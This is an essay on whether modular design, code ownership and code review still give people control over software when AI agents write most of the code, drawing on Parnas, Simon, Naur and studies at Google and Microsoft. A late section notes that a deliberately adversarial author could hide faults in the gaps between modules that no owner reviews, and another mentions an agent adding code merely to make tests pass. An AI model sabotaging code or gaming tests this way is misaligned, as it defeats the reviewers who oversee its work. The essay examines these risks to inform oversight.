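# Modular software engineering as a precedent for human oversight of AI-written code

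## How people run large codebases and what AI authorship changes

A codebase is all the source code for a piece of software. Decades ago, large codebases grew too big for any one person to read. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone, has tens of millions of lines, and some companies have far bigger codebases. People keep such systems working by dividing the code into parts, making someone responsible for each part, and having a second person review most edits before they take effect. Programmers developed these practices for code written by other people. AI systems now write most of the new code at some of the companies that build them. Those companies still largely follow the same practices, but how much control this gives people over the result is an open question.

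### From an edit to a release

A module is a part of a program that someone can change without changing the rest, as long as its interface stays the same. The interface is the set of operations the module offers to other code, and how those operations behave. For example, an online shop might have a module that works out delivery dates. Its interface might be a single operation that takes a postcode and the time of an order and returns a date. The checkout page, the confirmation email and the warehouse's packing list all use that operation. The checkout page's programmers don't need to know whether the date comes from a stored table of courier schedules or from a live query to the courier.

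Suppose customers who order just before midnight see a delivery date that is one day too early. An engineer traces the fault to the delivery module, finds that the code reads the clock in the wrong time zone, and edits four lines in a private copy of the code. The shared version is kept in a repository, which stores every past version and a record of who changed what and when. Some companies have a separate repository for each product. Others, including Google, keep most or all of their code in a single repository, called a monorepo, so that an engineer can change a module and everything that uses it in one step.

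The engineer then proposes the edit as a change (called a patch by Linux developers, a diff at Meta and a pull request on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code). The change contains the four lines, a sentence or two explaining them and, in a well-run team, a new test. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known case, here an order placed at 11:58 p.m., and compares the result with the right answer. Submitting the change automatically runs the new test and the existing tests, often thousands, for the delivery module and the code that depends on it. If any fail, the engineer has to fix the problem.

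If they pass, the change goes to code review, where a person other than its author examines it before it joins the codebase. The reviewer sees the old lines beside the new ones and can ask questions, object, or suggest another approach. Catching bugs is only part of the purpose. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which just 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects, while the others did things like pass on context, teach, and uphold the team's norms.

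Many large projects also require approval from an owner, the person or team with the final word on changes to a given part of the code. Open-source projects such as Linux usually call owners "maintainers". In a company, a file in the repository often lists the owners of each folder, and the software that manages the repository blocks a change until one of them approves it. The reviewer and the owner are often the same person.

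Once the owner approves, the author merges the change, which makes it part of the shared version that everyone else builds on. Engineers later deploy the new version, usually to a few of the shop's servers first, and watch for errors. If orders begin to fail, someone reverts the change by merging another one that restores the old lines, which also brings back the original bug of showing wrong dates near midnight. Reverting cannot recall emails that have gone out or recover records that the faulty version overwrote, and it becomes harder once other people have built on the change.

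### What oversight of code means

Oversight of code means that, for every part of the codebase, an accountable person can explain its purpose, judge proposed changes, find the cause of failures, and have faulty changes undone. No one has to understand the whole codebase. The owner of an online shop's delivery module may not know how the shop detects fraud, as long as someone else does and the two can reach each other. Large projects have long run this way, so it would not be new for a company to have no one who understands all of its AI-written code. AI authorship would change the situation if it left some part of the code with no one who understood it, or with an owner in name only.

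Of these abilities, undoing a change takes the least knowledge. An engineer on night duty who has never opened the delivery module can revert yesterday's change if the errors started yesterday. Finding the cause of a failure takes much more knowledge, and judging a change requires foreseeing failures that have not happened yet. A team could therefore lose most of its ability to judge changes and diagnose failures while still reverting changes without trouble. The repository's records would show little sign of this, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or glanced at it.

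Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that an AI system cannot be accountable, because it can suffer no fine, prison sentence or other consequence, so a person must be. The paper adds that nobody can take responsibility for what they do not understand. That seems too strong as a description of how institutions work, since executives answer for products whose workings they could not explain. Still, it shows why naming an owner is not enough. A named owner gives a company someone to blame after a failure, but whether that person could have prevented the failure, or can repair it, depends on what they know.

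### What changes when an agent writes the code

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. In the shop, an engineer could paste in a customer's complaint and leave the agent to search the repository, find the time-zone fault, edit the lines, write the test and submit the change. The steps after submission can stay the same.

AI authorship changes who understands a change by the time it merges. A human author had to work out the fault in order to fix it, so at least one person understood the new code, and a careful reviewer would understand it too. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, and if the reviewer only skims it, there may be no one who does. Some programmers use the term "cognitive debt" for the resulting gap between the code a team runs and what its members understand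 of it.

The agent can help to close the gap as well as open it, since it can read old code and explain it on request. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI development, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the machines and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging option as the cause, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company thinks it would normally have taken two or three days. It is debatable whether this counts as a person finding the cause. The engineer could at least check the answer, because a crash that appears when the option is on and disappears when it is off is good evidence, whoever discovered it. The same account quotes an employee who says that on days when everything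 breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

The amount of code has also grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. GitHub handled roughly one billion commits (saved sets of edits, several of which may make up one change) in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was handling 275 million a week, about fourteen times the average rate in 2025. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, says that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

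Anthropic has responded by having an automated Claude reviewer check nearly every change for bugs and security flaws before a person reviews it. A person still approves what merges but decides how closely to look at each change. According to Osmani, engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect. That figure covers false alarms but not missed bugs. Anthropic also went back over the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that the automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of them had it read every change. That is a useful gain, given that the company's own engineers had let those bugs through, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

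### How much code AI writes

The most recent figures from a company's own statements are Anthropic's. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the proportion of code that Claude writes in its headline. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2. According to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026), which draws on the amended filing, Claude accounted for more than 90% of contributions to the company's code repository in September, and engineers' average daily code output in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Anthropic cautions that the second figure measures volume, and that engineering productivity has not risen to match. A company about to sell shares has an interest in making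 its product look capable, though US law also makes it liable for false statements in such a filing.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on April 22, 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, and Meta was aiming for something similar by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). In October 2026, Pichai said that the percentage was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that its models were authoring or co-authoring a percentage of its code similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI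 Is the New AGI*.

The fifteen-point gap between Anthropic's figure and Google's is not evidence that Anthropic is ahead, because the two companies may count differently. "Co-authoring" could cover a function that a person wrote and a model tidied up, which a stricter count would leave out. *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, points out that Google has not defined how it arrives at its figure. Survey estimates are even less precise. In 2025 Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, and EconoTimes reports that on average they estimated AI's share of the code they committed or contributed at 42%. That estimate relies on memory and includes code that AI "significantly assisted". No one has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

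Even within one company, the measure can vary. In May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80%, while its leaders were publicly saying 90% or more. Both could be true because they counted different code. The leaders' estimate included scripts and experimental code, which people write quickly and often throw away. The 80% figure covered only lines merged into production, the code that runs the company's services, that its tracking system could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers that figure conservative because the tracking has gaps and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. The increase from over 80% in May to over 90% in September may therefore reflect a real rise, a different way of counting, or both. The same is true of the increase from eight times the 2024 output to more than 45 times in a single quarter. The earlier number describes the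 typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running very large teams of agents can raise substantially.

Writing the code is also a smaller task than deciding what to write. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far lower than Claude's share of the code. For oversight, it also matters how much of the AI-written code a person read, which none of these percentages measure. Google's condition that engineers approve the code doesn't ensure that they read it, since people can approve code they haven't read.

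### Three views of whether the old practices still work

The most reassuring view is that the practices carry over. Owners have always approved code from people they barely knew, relying on tests, clear interfaces and the option to revert, so it should matter little that a machine now writes the code. Others hold that those practices worked only because people read and understood the code. Ewerlöf would waive reading for personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation and software built as a weapon, but not for healthcare, finance or aviation, and thinks people should work harder to understand code when a fault could do more harm. Osmani expects machine checks to replace reading for most code, while a person still owns each decision to ship. Once people trusted an older code generator, they could keep trusting it, because the same input always gave the same output. A language model offers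 no such guarantee, so on this view the trust has to come from the checks around it, and how soon a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are easy for the shop's delivery dates, but reverting the software that sets the dose on a hospital pump can't undo harm already done to a patient.

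## Theory of what modules let a reader ignore

A reviewer usually reads only a small part of the program around a change. Whether that is safe depends on how the designers divided the program. The classic account of how to divide a program is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). In it, David Parnas, then at Carnegie-Mellon University, divided one small program in two different ways.

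### One program divided two ways

The program makes a keyword-in-context index, a list in which people can look up a title by any word in it. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, which produces all the "circular shifts" of that line, and then prints the shifts of all the lines in a single alphabetical list. The title "War and Peace" gives the entries "and Peace War", "Peace War and" and "War and Peace", so someone who remembers only "Peace" can find the book under P.

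Parnas thought most programmers would divide this program by its processing steps, as in a flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory and packs the characters four to a memory cell. The next builds a table showing where each shift begins, another sorts that table, another prints the result, and a small control module runs the others in order. The modules pass their results as tables in memory, so each module's programmers have to know how those tables are laid out.

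Parnas's alternative begins with a list of decisions that someone may later want to change. A line-storage module holds the text and offers operations such as "return the third character of the second word of line 40". Other modules use those operations and contain nothing that depends on how the characters are stored. A shifting module offers similar operations for the circular shifts, and a sorting module has an operation that returns, for example, the tenth shift in alphabetical order. Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the other modules, and its interface reveals as little as possible about that decision.

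Parnas then went through five likely changes and worked out which modules a programmer would have to edit.

| Decision that changes | Modules to edit if divided by processing step | Modules to edit if divided by information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a cell | All of them | Line storage |
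| Making an index of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list before printing starts | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The two versions might use the same algorithms and could even be identical once assembled, but they differ in what each programmer has to know. By "module" Parnas meant an assignment of responsibility, close to what an owner has today, rather than a piece of the running program. Someone reviewing a change to the way characters are packed would have to look at one module under information hiding and at all of them under the flowchart division. Parnas also thought people could understand the information-hiding version one module at a time, and the other version only as a whole, though he called this a subjective judgment.

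Parnas's example is thin evidence. He pointed out that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two. The information-hiding version had been tried in nothing more demanding than a student project. The argument rests on its logic, which is hard to fault. Code that never relies on a decision does not have to change when that decision changes.

Information hiding requires someone to guess correctly which decisions will change. Parnas found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order in which the shifting module would number the shifts, although no other module needed to know it. Specifying the order ruled out a later version that produced the shifts already sorted. Information hiding also doesn't help much with a change that nobody foresaw. If a library wanted authors' names in italics, the programmers might have to edit the input, storage and output modules together,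 because all three had been designed for plain text.

### Watchmakers and weak links

Ten years earlier, *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) made a more general argument for building things out of parts. Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and was a pioneer of AI, told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora puts together stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so when Hora answers the phone, only the assembly in hand falls apart.

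Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time Tempus or Hora adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only after adding 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten in a row, which works about 90% of the time, but has to do it 111 times per watch (100 small assemblies, 10 larger ones and the watch itself).

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora, but the correct ratio is about 2,000. Simon counted each of Hora's attempts at an assembly as five parts' work, though most attempts succeed and take all ten. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, adding *n* parts in a row takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01 tries at adding a part. That is about 2.3 million tries for Tempus's 1,000 parts and 10.6 for each of Hora's 111 ten-part assemblies, or about 1,170 in total for Hora. The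 gap is still large. At one second per part, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 minutes and Tempus in 27 days of continuous work.

A mistake in code is like the phone call that interrupts a watchmaker. If a programmer makes a mistake inside a well-separated module, the team has to redo only part of that module. The comparison is loose, because a finished assembly of watch parts stays finished, while software modules keep affecting one another for as long as the program runs.

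Simon also had an answer to this, which he called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts within each group affect one another strongly, but the groups affect one another only weakly. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours those in the same room will be about equally warm, though the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building without tracking individual cubicles. A room's temperature is almost independent of the other rooms over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on their overall temperatures.

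A reviewer who reads one module and ignores the insides of the others treats the codebase like that building. Simon claimed only that such ideas "may have relevance" to other kinds of system. He also left open how far the world is built this way, and how far people fail to notice the parts that are not. So a reviewer can safely ignore the other modules only to the extent that the particular codebase keeps them separate.

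### How much a reviewer has to read

Suppose a codebase of one million lines is divided into 100 modules of 10,000 lines each, and a reviewer has to judge a change to a module that is new to them. The module exchanges data with five neighbours, and each neighbour's interface takes 300 lines to describe. With the shortcut, the reviewer reads only the module and the five interfaces, which is 10,000 + 5 × 300 = 11,500 lines, or a little over 1% of the codebase. At 500 lines an hour, that takes about three working days, compared with a year for the whole codebase.

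Modules reduce how much a reviewer has to read for each change, but the total still grows with the number of changes. If people submit 20 changes a week, each to a different module and each with a new reviewer, the reviewers read 230,000 lines between them. If coding agents raise that to 60 changes a week, the reviewers read 690,000 lines.

The team might be able to compensate by dividing the code into smaller modules. To keep total reading at its original level, each review would have to shrink to about 3,830 lines. With the interfaces unchanged, that leaves 2,330 lines for the module, so the team would need about 430 modules instead of 100. However, smaller modules usually have to call on more neighbours, so some of the reading saved inside the modules would return as interfaces. If changes increased eightfold, to match the growth in the typical Anthropic engineer's merged code, each review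 would have to shrink to 1,440 lines. The five interfaces alone are longer than that, so no further division of the code would be enough.

Experienced owners do much better than the reviewer in this example, because they already know the module and can read just the edited lines and the code they affect. But when the number of changes triples, so does the number of edited lines. The owner's knowledge of the module also goes out of date sooner, so experience helps less as the pace rises. The remaining options are to add reviewers, read less of each change, or have machines do some of the checking.

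### How far a change can reach

The example assumed that a reviewer could stop at five interfaces. Propagation cost measures how far the effects of a change might travel in a real codebase. It is the share of the system that a change to one file can reach, directly or through a chain of other files, averaged over all files.

Suppose a program has four files, in which A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. A change to C can affect C, B and A. A change to B can affect B and A, while a change to A or D can affect only that file. That makes 7 of the 16 possible pairs of changed and affected files, so the propagation cost is 44%. If someone edits C so that it uses A, the three files form a loop, a change to any of them can affect all three, and the propagation cost rises to 10 out of 16, or 63%. The edit might be a single line, and a reviewer looking only at C could easily see nothing wrong with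 it.

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) applied this kind of analysis to Linux and the Mozilla web browser. They drew up a grid with a row and a column for every file, marked where one file depended on another, and used the grid to work out the indirect dependencies. The two programs were structured very differently. Linux, which volunteers and companies around the world had developed in the open, was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, which a single company, Netscape, had developed. The researchers then followed Mozilla through a redesign that its developers undertook to make it more modular.

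*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014), a larger study by the same three researchers, suggests how much such efforts can change. It examined 1,286 releases of 17 programs and looked for the "Core" of each, the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. The Core contained 33% of the files in an early version of Mozilla and 2.7% in the last version studied. Programs that do the same job can also differ widely. The Core held 7.4% of the files in the latest Linux release in the sample and almost 26% in Open Solaris, another operating system.

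The study also compared five pairs of programs of similar size and purpose, one open-source and one commercial. The open-source program had the smaller Core in every pair. For financial software, the Core made up 3.4% of the open-source program and 69.6% of the commercial one. One explanation is that programmers who share an office can resolve dependencies by talking, while those scattered around the world need parts they can work on separately. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because it covered only five pairs and the programs were not a random sample. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to watch how agents structure code, because an agent that can search the entire repository in seconds has less need of separate parts than a volunteer working alone.

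Core files can be scattered across folders, which is awkward for people who assign owners by folder. In one early version of Linux, 118 of the 2,419 files were Core, and they were spread over eight of the ten top-level folders, so an owner of any one folder would have seen only some of them. Counting each file's direct dependencies also fails to show how far a change can spread. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, an analysis of Mozilla's later browser, reports that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect, on average, 10 other files directly and more than 2,300 indirectly. The number of direct dependencies had been falling, but propagation cost had stayed the same.

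Propagation cost counts the routes by which a change in one file could affect others. Most changes affect no other files, because they preserve the behaviour those files rely on, as Parnas's change to the packing of characters did. The Firefox figure therefore does not mean that a reviewer should read 2,300 files. The measure can also miss routes. Two modules that read and write the same database table may affect each other even if neither calls the other. So a low propagation cost is a good sign about a codebase, but it cannot show that a particular change is safe.

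### Behaviour that no interface promised

Suppose the online shop's delivery module looks up dates in a stored table within a few thousandths of a second, so the checkout page's programmers request a date separately for every item in the basket. If the delivery team then switches to live queries to the courier, customers with forty items wait half a minute for the page to load, even though the module still meets its interface specification.

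Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. The standard example among Google's engineers is a hash table, a common way of storing items that can return them in an arbitrary order. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but some write code that does, often by accident. Some programming languages now shuffle the order to prevent this, but Google's engineers have found code that uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers and would break if the shuffling stopped.

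Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, have the same problem. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes it in LLVM, a widely used compiler project. If the compiler's own code relies on something like the order of items in a hash table, its output can vary from one build to the next.

The law is a serious objection to reading one module at a time. The delivery module's reviewer can't find the problem in that module or its interface, because the mistake is in the checkout page. The checkout page's reviewer could have objected when the loop over the basket was added, but the page was fast then.

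Programmers can make it harder to depend on such behaviour by accident. *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes how Google learned to do this with a component called GoodFastHash. A comment in the code warned that the method of calculation might change, but people relied on the existing results anyway, in tests and in live systems, which delayed improvements for years. For its replacement, engineers mixed a random number into every calculation, so that code relying on a particular result would soon fail its tests. They have since replaced the method of calculation completely without the same delays. The protection makes some operations slower, so Kennelly advises using it only for details that are likely to change, which is much the same judgment that Parnas asked designers to make.

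This reply should work for agents at least as well as for people. An agent that tries something, runs the tests and keeps whatever passes could easily come to depend on unpromised behaviour. If that behaviour varies from run to run, the tests have a good chance of exposing the mistake before a reviewer has to. Varying behaviour doesn't help with anything nobody thought to vary, such as the delivery module's speed.

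### Speed and security

Speed poses a different problem, because no single module is responsible for it. If a page calls on twenty modules and each becomes a twentieth of a second slower, the page takes a second longer, even though each module's owner approved a delay that seemed harmless. Information hiding can itself slow a program down. Parnas warned that his version would be much less efficient than the conventional one if every request to another module ran as an ordinary procedure call, because there would be so many calls. He proposed a tool that would merge code from different modules when preparing the program to run, while people kept reading and editing the modules separately. Modern compilers do much of this automatically.

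Two modules can be insecure together even if each looks reasonable to someone who reads it alone. Suppose the checkout page passes on whatever the customer types as a postcode because its programmer expected the delivery module to reject anything dangerous, while the delivery module's programmer expected the checkout page to have done so already. A flaw may also lie deep in the software that a team's own code depends on. Google's engineers give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a widely used encryption library. Companies had to install the repair quickly even though their own code had not caused the problem, and they could do so only if they were able to update software they had come to take for granted.

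The usual remedy is to make someone responsible for the property as well as for the parts. A security team can follow customers' data through every module that handles it, and a performance team can time whole pages. These people need to read across module boundaries, so the 11,500-line calculation does not apply to them. Programmers can also turn some system-wide requirements into rules that a machine checks everywhere. Kennelly's example is data that several parts of a program may try to change at once. Programmers label the data with the lock that protects it, and the compiler rejects any code that uses the data without holding that lock. In the shop, the delivery module could accept only postcodes that had passed a standard check. Such rules reduce what people have to notice, but someone still has to think of them.

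### Whether understanding can be rebuilt from code

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that a competent person cannot learn what matters about a module by reading it, contrary to what everything so far has assumed. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up of how a program deals with some part of the world, which he called the theory of the program. He considered code and documents secondary, and thought they could never contain all of the theory.

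His chief example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same programming language, on a different computer, and decided to build on Group A's work. Group B received the full code with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from Group A. When Group B proposed ways to add the extensions, Group A saw at once that several of the major proposals added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, instead of using facilities already built into it and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

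Other programmers later took over Group B's compiler without help from Group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

Naur said that people who have a program's theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a new requirement. He considered a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and gives useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought that reviving such a program from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team would usually do better to rewrite it.

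The compiler story is persuasive but anecdotal. Naur said his examples came from his own experience or from people directly involved, and he had no comparison with a team that had better documents or more time to study them. He also wrote before AI models could answer questions about documents. Today, someone in Group B's position could give a model the code and documentation, describe a proposed extension, and ask whether the compiler already had a facility for it. Group B had all the necessary information in writing but had difficulty seeing which parts mattered, and a model can help with that.

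Naur thought no machine could do so, because fitting a new requirement into a program means seeing how it resembles what the program already does. He argued that nobody can reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can write rules for recognizing a face or a tune. Software has since learned to recognize faces and tunes from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. So Naur may have been right that people can't state the rules, but it no longer follows that only people can recognize such resemblances.

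His three abilities still make a good test of what a model can recover. A model has the best chance at fitting in new requirements, and teams can check whether it uses the existing structure or adds patches around it. Explaining how the program relates to the world is harder if the relevant facts were never written down. The shop's delivery module might add a day to every order for a certain island because a courier once mentioned on the phone that the ferry was unreliable. A model can find the extra day in the code and suggest a plausible reason for it, but neither the model nor the team can tell from the code whether that was the real reason, or whether the ferry has since improved.

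Agents may leave better records of why code was written than most human programmers do, because a company can keep the instructions an agent received and the notes it made as it worked. But if an agent added a line only because it made a test pass, there is no deeper reason to find in the records.

None of this gives anyone the theory. Group B's members did not know they had overlooked something, so they did not ask about it. Group A's members noticed because they already understood the design. An automated reviewer might notice too, but the owner would need some understanding of the design to judge whether its objection was sound. Naur compared learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument, because people learn both by practising alongside someone who already has the skill. If that is right, an owner who only asks an agent questions will understand less than one who makes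 some of the changes, and a team can build up cognitive debt even with a machine that could explain every line. Having agents rewrite a dead program from scratch would follow Naur's advice only if people took enough part in the work to form a theory of the new program.

Naur also wrote that a theory has no natural division into parts. This is a problem when each owner knows only one module. Ten owners may each understand their own part while nobody understands why there are ten parts or what belongs in each, and Group B's mistakes were largely of that kind. In practice, some people have to know the overall design, in addition to those who know the modules.

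### The author that the practice assumes

Parnas, Simon and Naur all assumed that a program's authors want it to work. In Simon's story the phone rings at random, regardless of which interruption would destroy the most work. Google's engineers say that Hyrum's law holds even with the best intentions, excellent engineers and solid code review, and their defences guard against people relying on the wrong thing by accident. Engineers developed modules, ownership and review to contain honest mistakes. An author working against the reviewer could choose where to put a fault, including in the gaps between modules where no owner is looking, so a good record of containing mistakes is weak evidence that these practices would contain sabotage.

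## Company monorepos and studies of ownership and review among human authors

Most research on how well ownership and review work dates from before coding agents. Between 2010 and 2020, researchers studied these practices at Google, at Microsoft and in open-source projects, where people wrote nearly all the code. Their findings provide a baseline. For example, if most AI-written changes merge without comment, that is a sign that review has declined only if people used to comment on each other's changes. The findings can't show whether the practices still work when agents write the code. Nearly all the results are also correlations, because no one randomly assigned projects to have more review or clearer owners.

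### Google's single repository

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) described the monorepo that 95% of Google's developers used. In January 2015 it held about two billion lines of code in nine million source files, and more than 25,000 developers shared it. In 2014 they changed about 15 million lines a week, roughly as many as the Linux kernel contained at the time.

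Most Google engineers can read nearly every file and propose changes to it. A directory's owners are usually the people who work on that project, and a change needs approval from one of them. Someone Google has certified in the programming language's style and conventions must also have written or approved the change, a requirement Google calls "readability". The owner judges whether the change belongs in that part of the codebase, and the certified reviewer judges whether others can read it. One person can do both, and an author who already meets both requirements usually needs only one colleague's approval.

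Automated tools do much of the remaining checking. Owners can add checks for their own directories to the tests that run before a merge. After the merge, an automated system rebuilds the code that depends on the change and undoes the change if much of that code breaks. Developers of a new feature often keep the old code beside the new and choose between them with a switch, so they can go back quickly if something goes wrong.

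Some changes affect thousands of files. Suppose the online shop's engineers want to rename the operation that looks up delivery dates, which the checkout page, the confirmation email and the packing list all use. At Google, an engineer could make all the edits at once with a find-and-replace tool and hand them to a program called Rosie. Rosie splits the edits by directory, tests each piece, sends it to that code's owners and merges it once they approve.

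With Rosie, engineers could easily make mechanical changes that created more review work than they were worth. Google responded to the resulting shortage of reviewers' time in 2013 by introducing a formal process in which a committee weighs the benefit of each large change against the time needed to review it. The number of changes made through Rosie then fell.

Automated systems were already committing 24,000 changes on a typical workday, compared with 16,000 by people. This is a limited precedent for coding agents, because an automated rename makes the same edit everywhere and the engineer who set it up understands it. Each owner only has to check that the edit fits their code. A coding agent's changes may have nothing in common with each other, so someone has to judge each one separately.

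Potvin and Levenberg described their own employer's system and had no similar company to compare it with. Their account is good evidence that thousands of people can work on a codebase this large without anyone knowing all of it, but it can't show how much owners and reviewers contributed compared with tests and Google's heavy spending on tools.

### How closely Google's reviewers looked

In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed the logs of about nine million changes that Google's developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. They left out changes that had no reviewer and tried to filter out those made by machines. The median change edited 24 lines, and more than a tenth edited only one. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, compared with 15 to 20 hours in earlier measurements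 at AMD and in three Microsoft projects. For over 80% of changes, the author responded to at most one round of comments.

At Google, where code review was compulsory, most changes received no comments apart from the approval itself. All 44 developers who answered a survey there considered review valuable, but only two said that comments on a recent change of theirs had found a bug.

Reviewers who leave no comments may still have read the code. Sadowski and colleagues used activity in the review tool to estimate that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. With 25,000 developers and about 100,000 changes a week, that is 48 minutes per change. The real average was probably lower, because the researchers included only developers with data for all five weeks measured. A few large changes could also account for much of the time. Even so, the estimate suggests that many reviewers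 did more than approve changes.

Although the median change was small, nearly all the edited lines must have arrived in larger changes. If half of the 100,000 weekly changes had 24 lines or fewer, together they contained at most 1.2 million lines, or 8% of the 15 million that Potvin and Levenberg counted. The average number of review comments per change peaked at 12.5, for changes of about 1,250 lines, which is one comment per hundred lines. Earlier studies had found that reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes get larger.

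Reviewers often approved changes without comment when humans wrote all the code, so it would be a mistake to assume, when judging the review of AI-written code, that colleagues used to discuss every line. With AI-written code, however, a change approved without comment may have no human author who understands it.

### What reviewers commented on at Microsoft

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that 14% of review comments concerned defects. They watched and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers during code reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments by topic.

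Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for doing reviews, and 39% gave improving the code in other ways. But the largest group of review comments, 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer wording or removing unused code. Questions and answers about what a change did and why were the second largest group, and defects were fourth. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logical errors, mostly simple ones such as a case the author had forgotten, and only five concerned security.

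Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance is risky. That seems right, but the 14% figure doesn't measure how well review finds bugs. They sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excluded cases where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. They also didn't know how many bugs the changes contained, so they couldn't say what share the reviewers caught. One comment that stops a security flaw may also be worth more than fifty about variable names.

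Their evidence on why reviewers miss serious problems is more useful. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, generally deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who couldn't follow a change went to talk to its author in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. So when a team loses its knowledge of a module, its reviews of that module are likely to become slower and shallower, and reviewers can miss problems that an experienced owner would have noticed.

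### Whether reviewed code had fewer bugs

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for a link between review and bugs in three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They treated each directory as a component and counted the bugs that developers fixed in it in the six months after a release. They defined "coverage" as the share of a component's changes that had been reviewed. They measured "participation" by counting changes that merged without discussion, changes that only their author had approved, and changes that someone approved faster than 200 lines an hour.

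They then used regression to estimate how the number of bugs varied with coverage while holding other factors constant, including the component's size, its earlier bugs and the number of people who had worked on it. Higher coverage went with fewer bugs in all four releases they studied, but the link was statistically significant in only two.

Their counts also allow a simpler comparison, between components where reviewers had looked at every change and all the others.

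| Release | Share with bugs, full coverage | Share with bugs, other components | Coverage significant in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) | Yes |
| Qt 5.1 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) | No |
| VTK 5.10 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) | Yes |
| ITK 4.3 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) | No |

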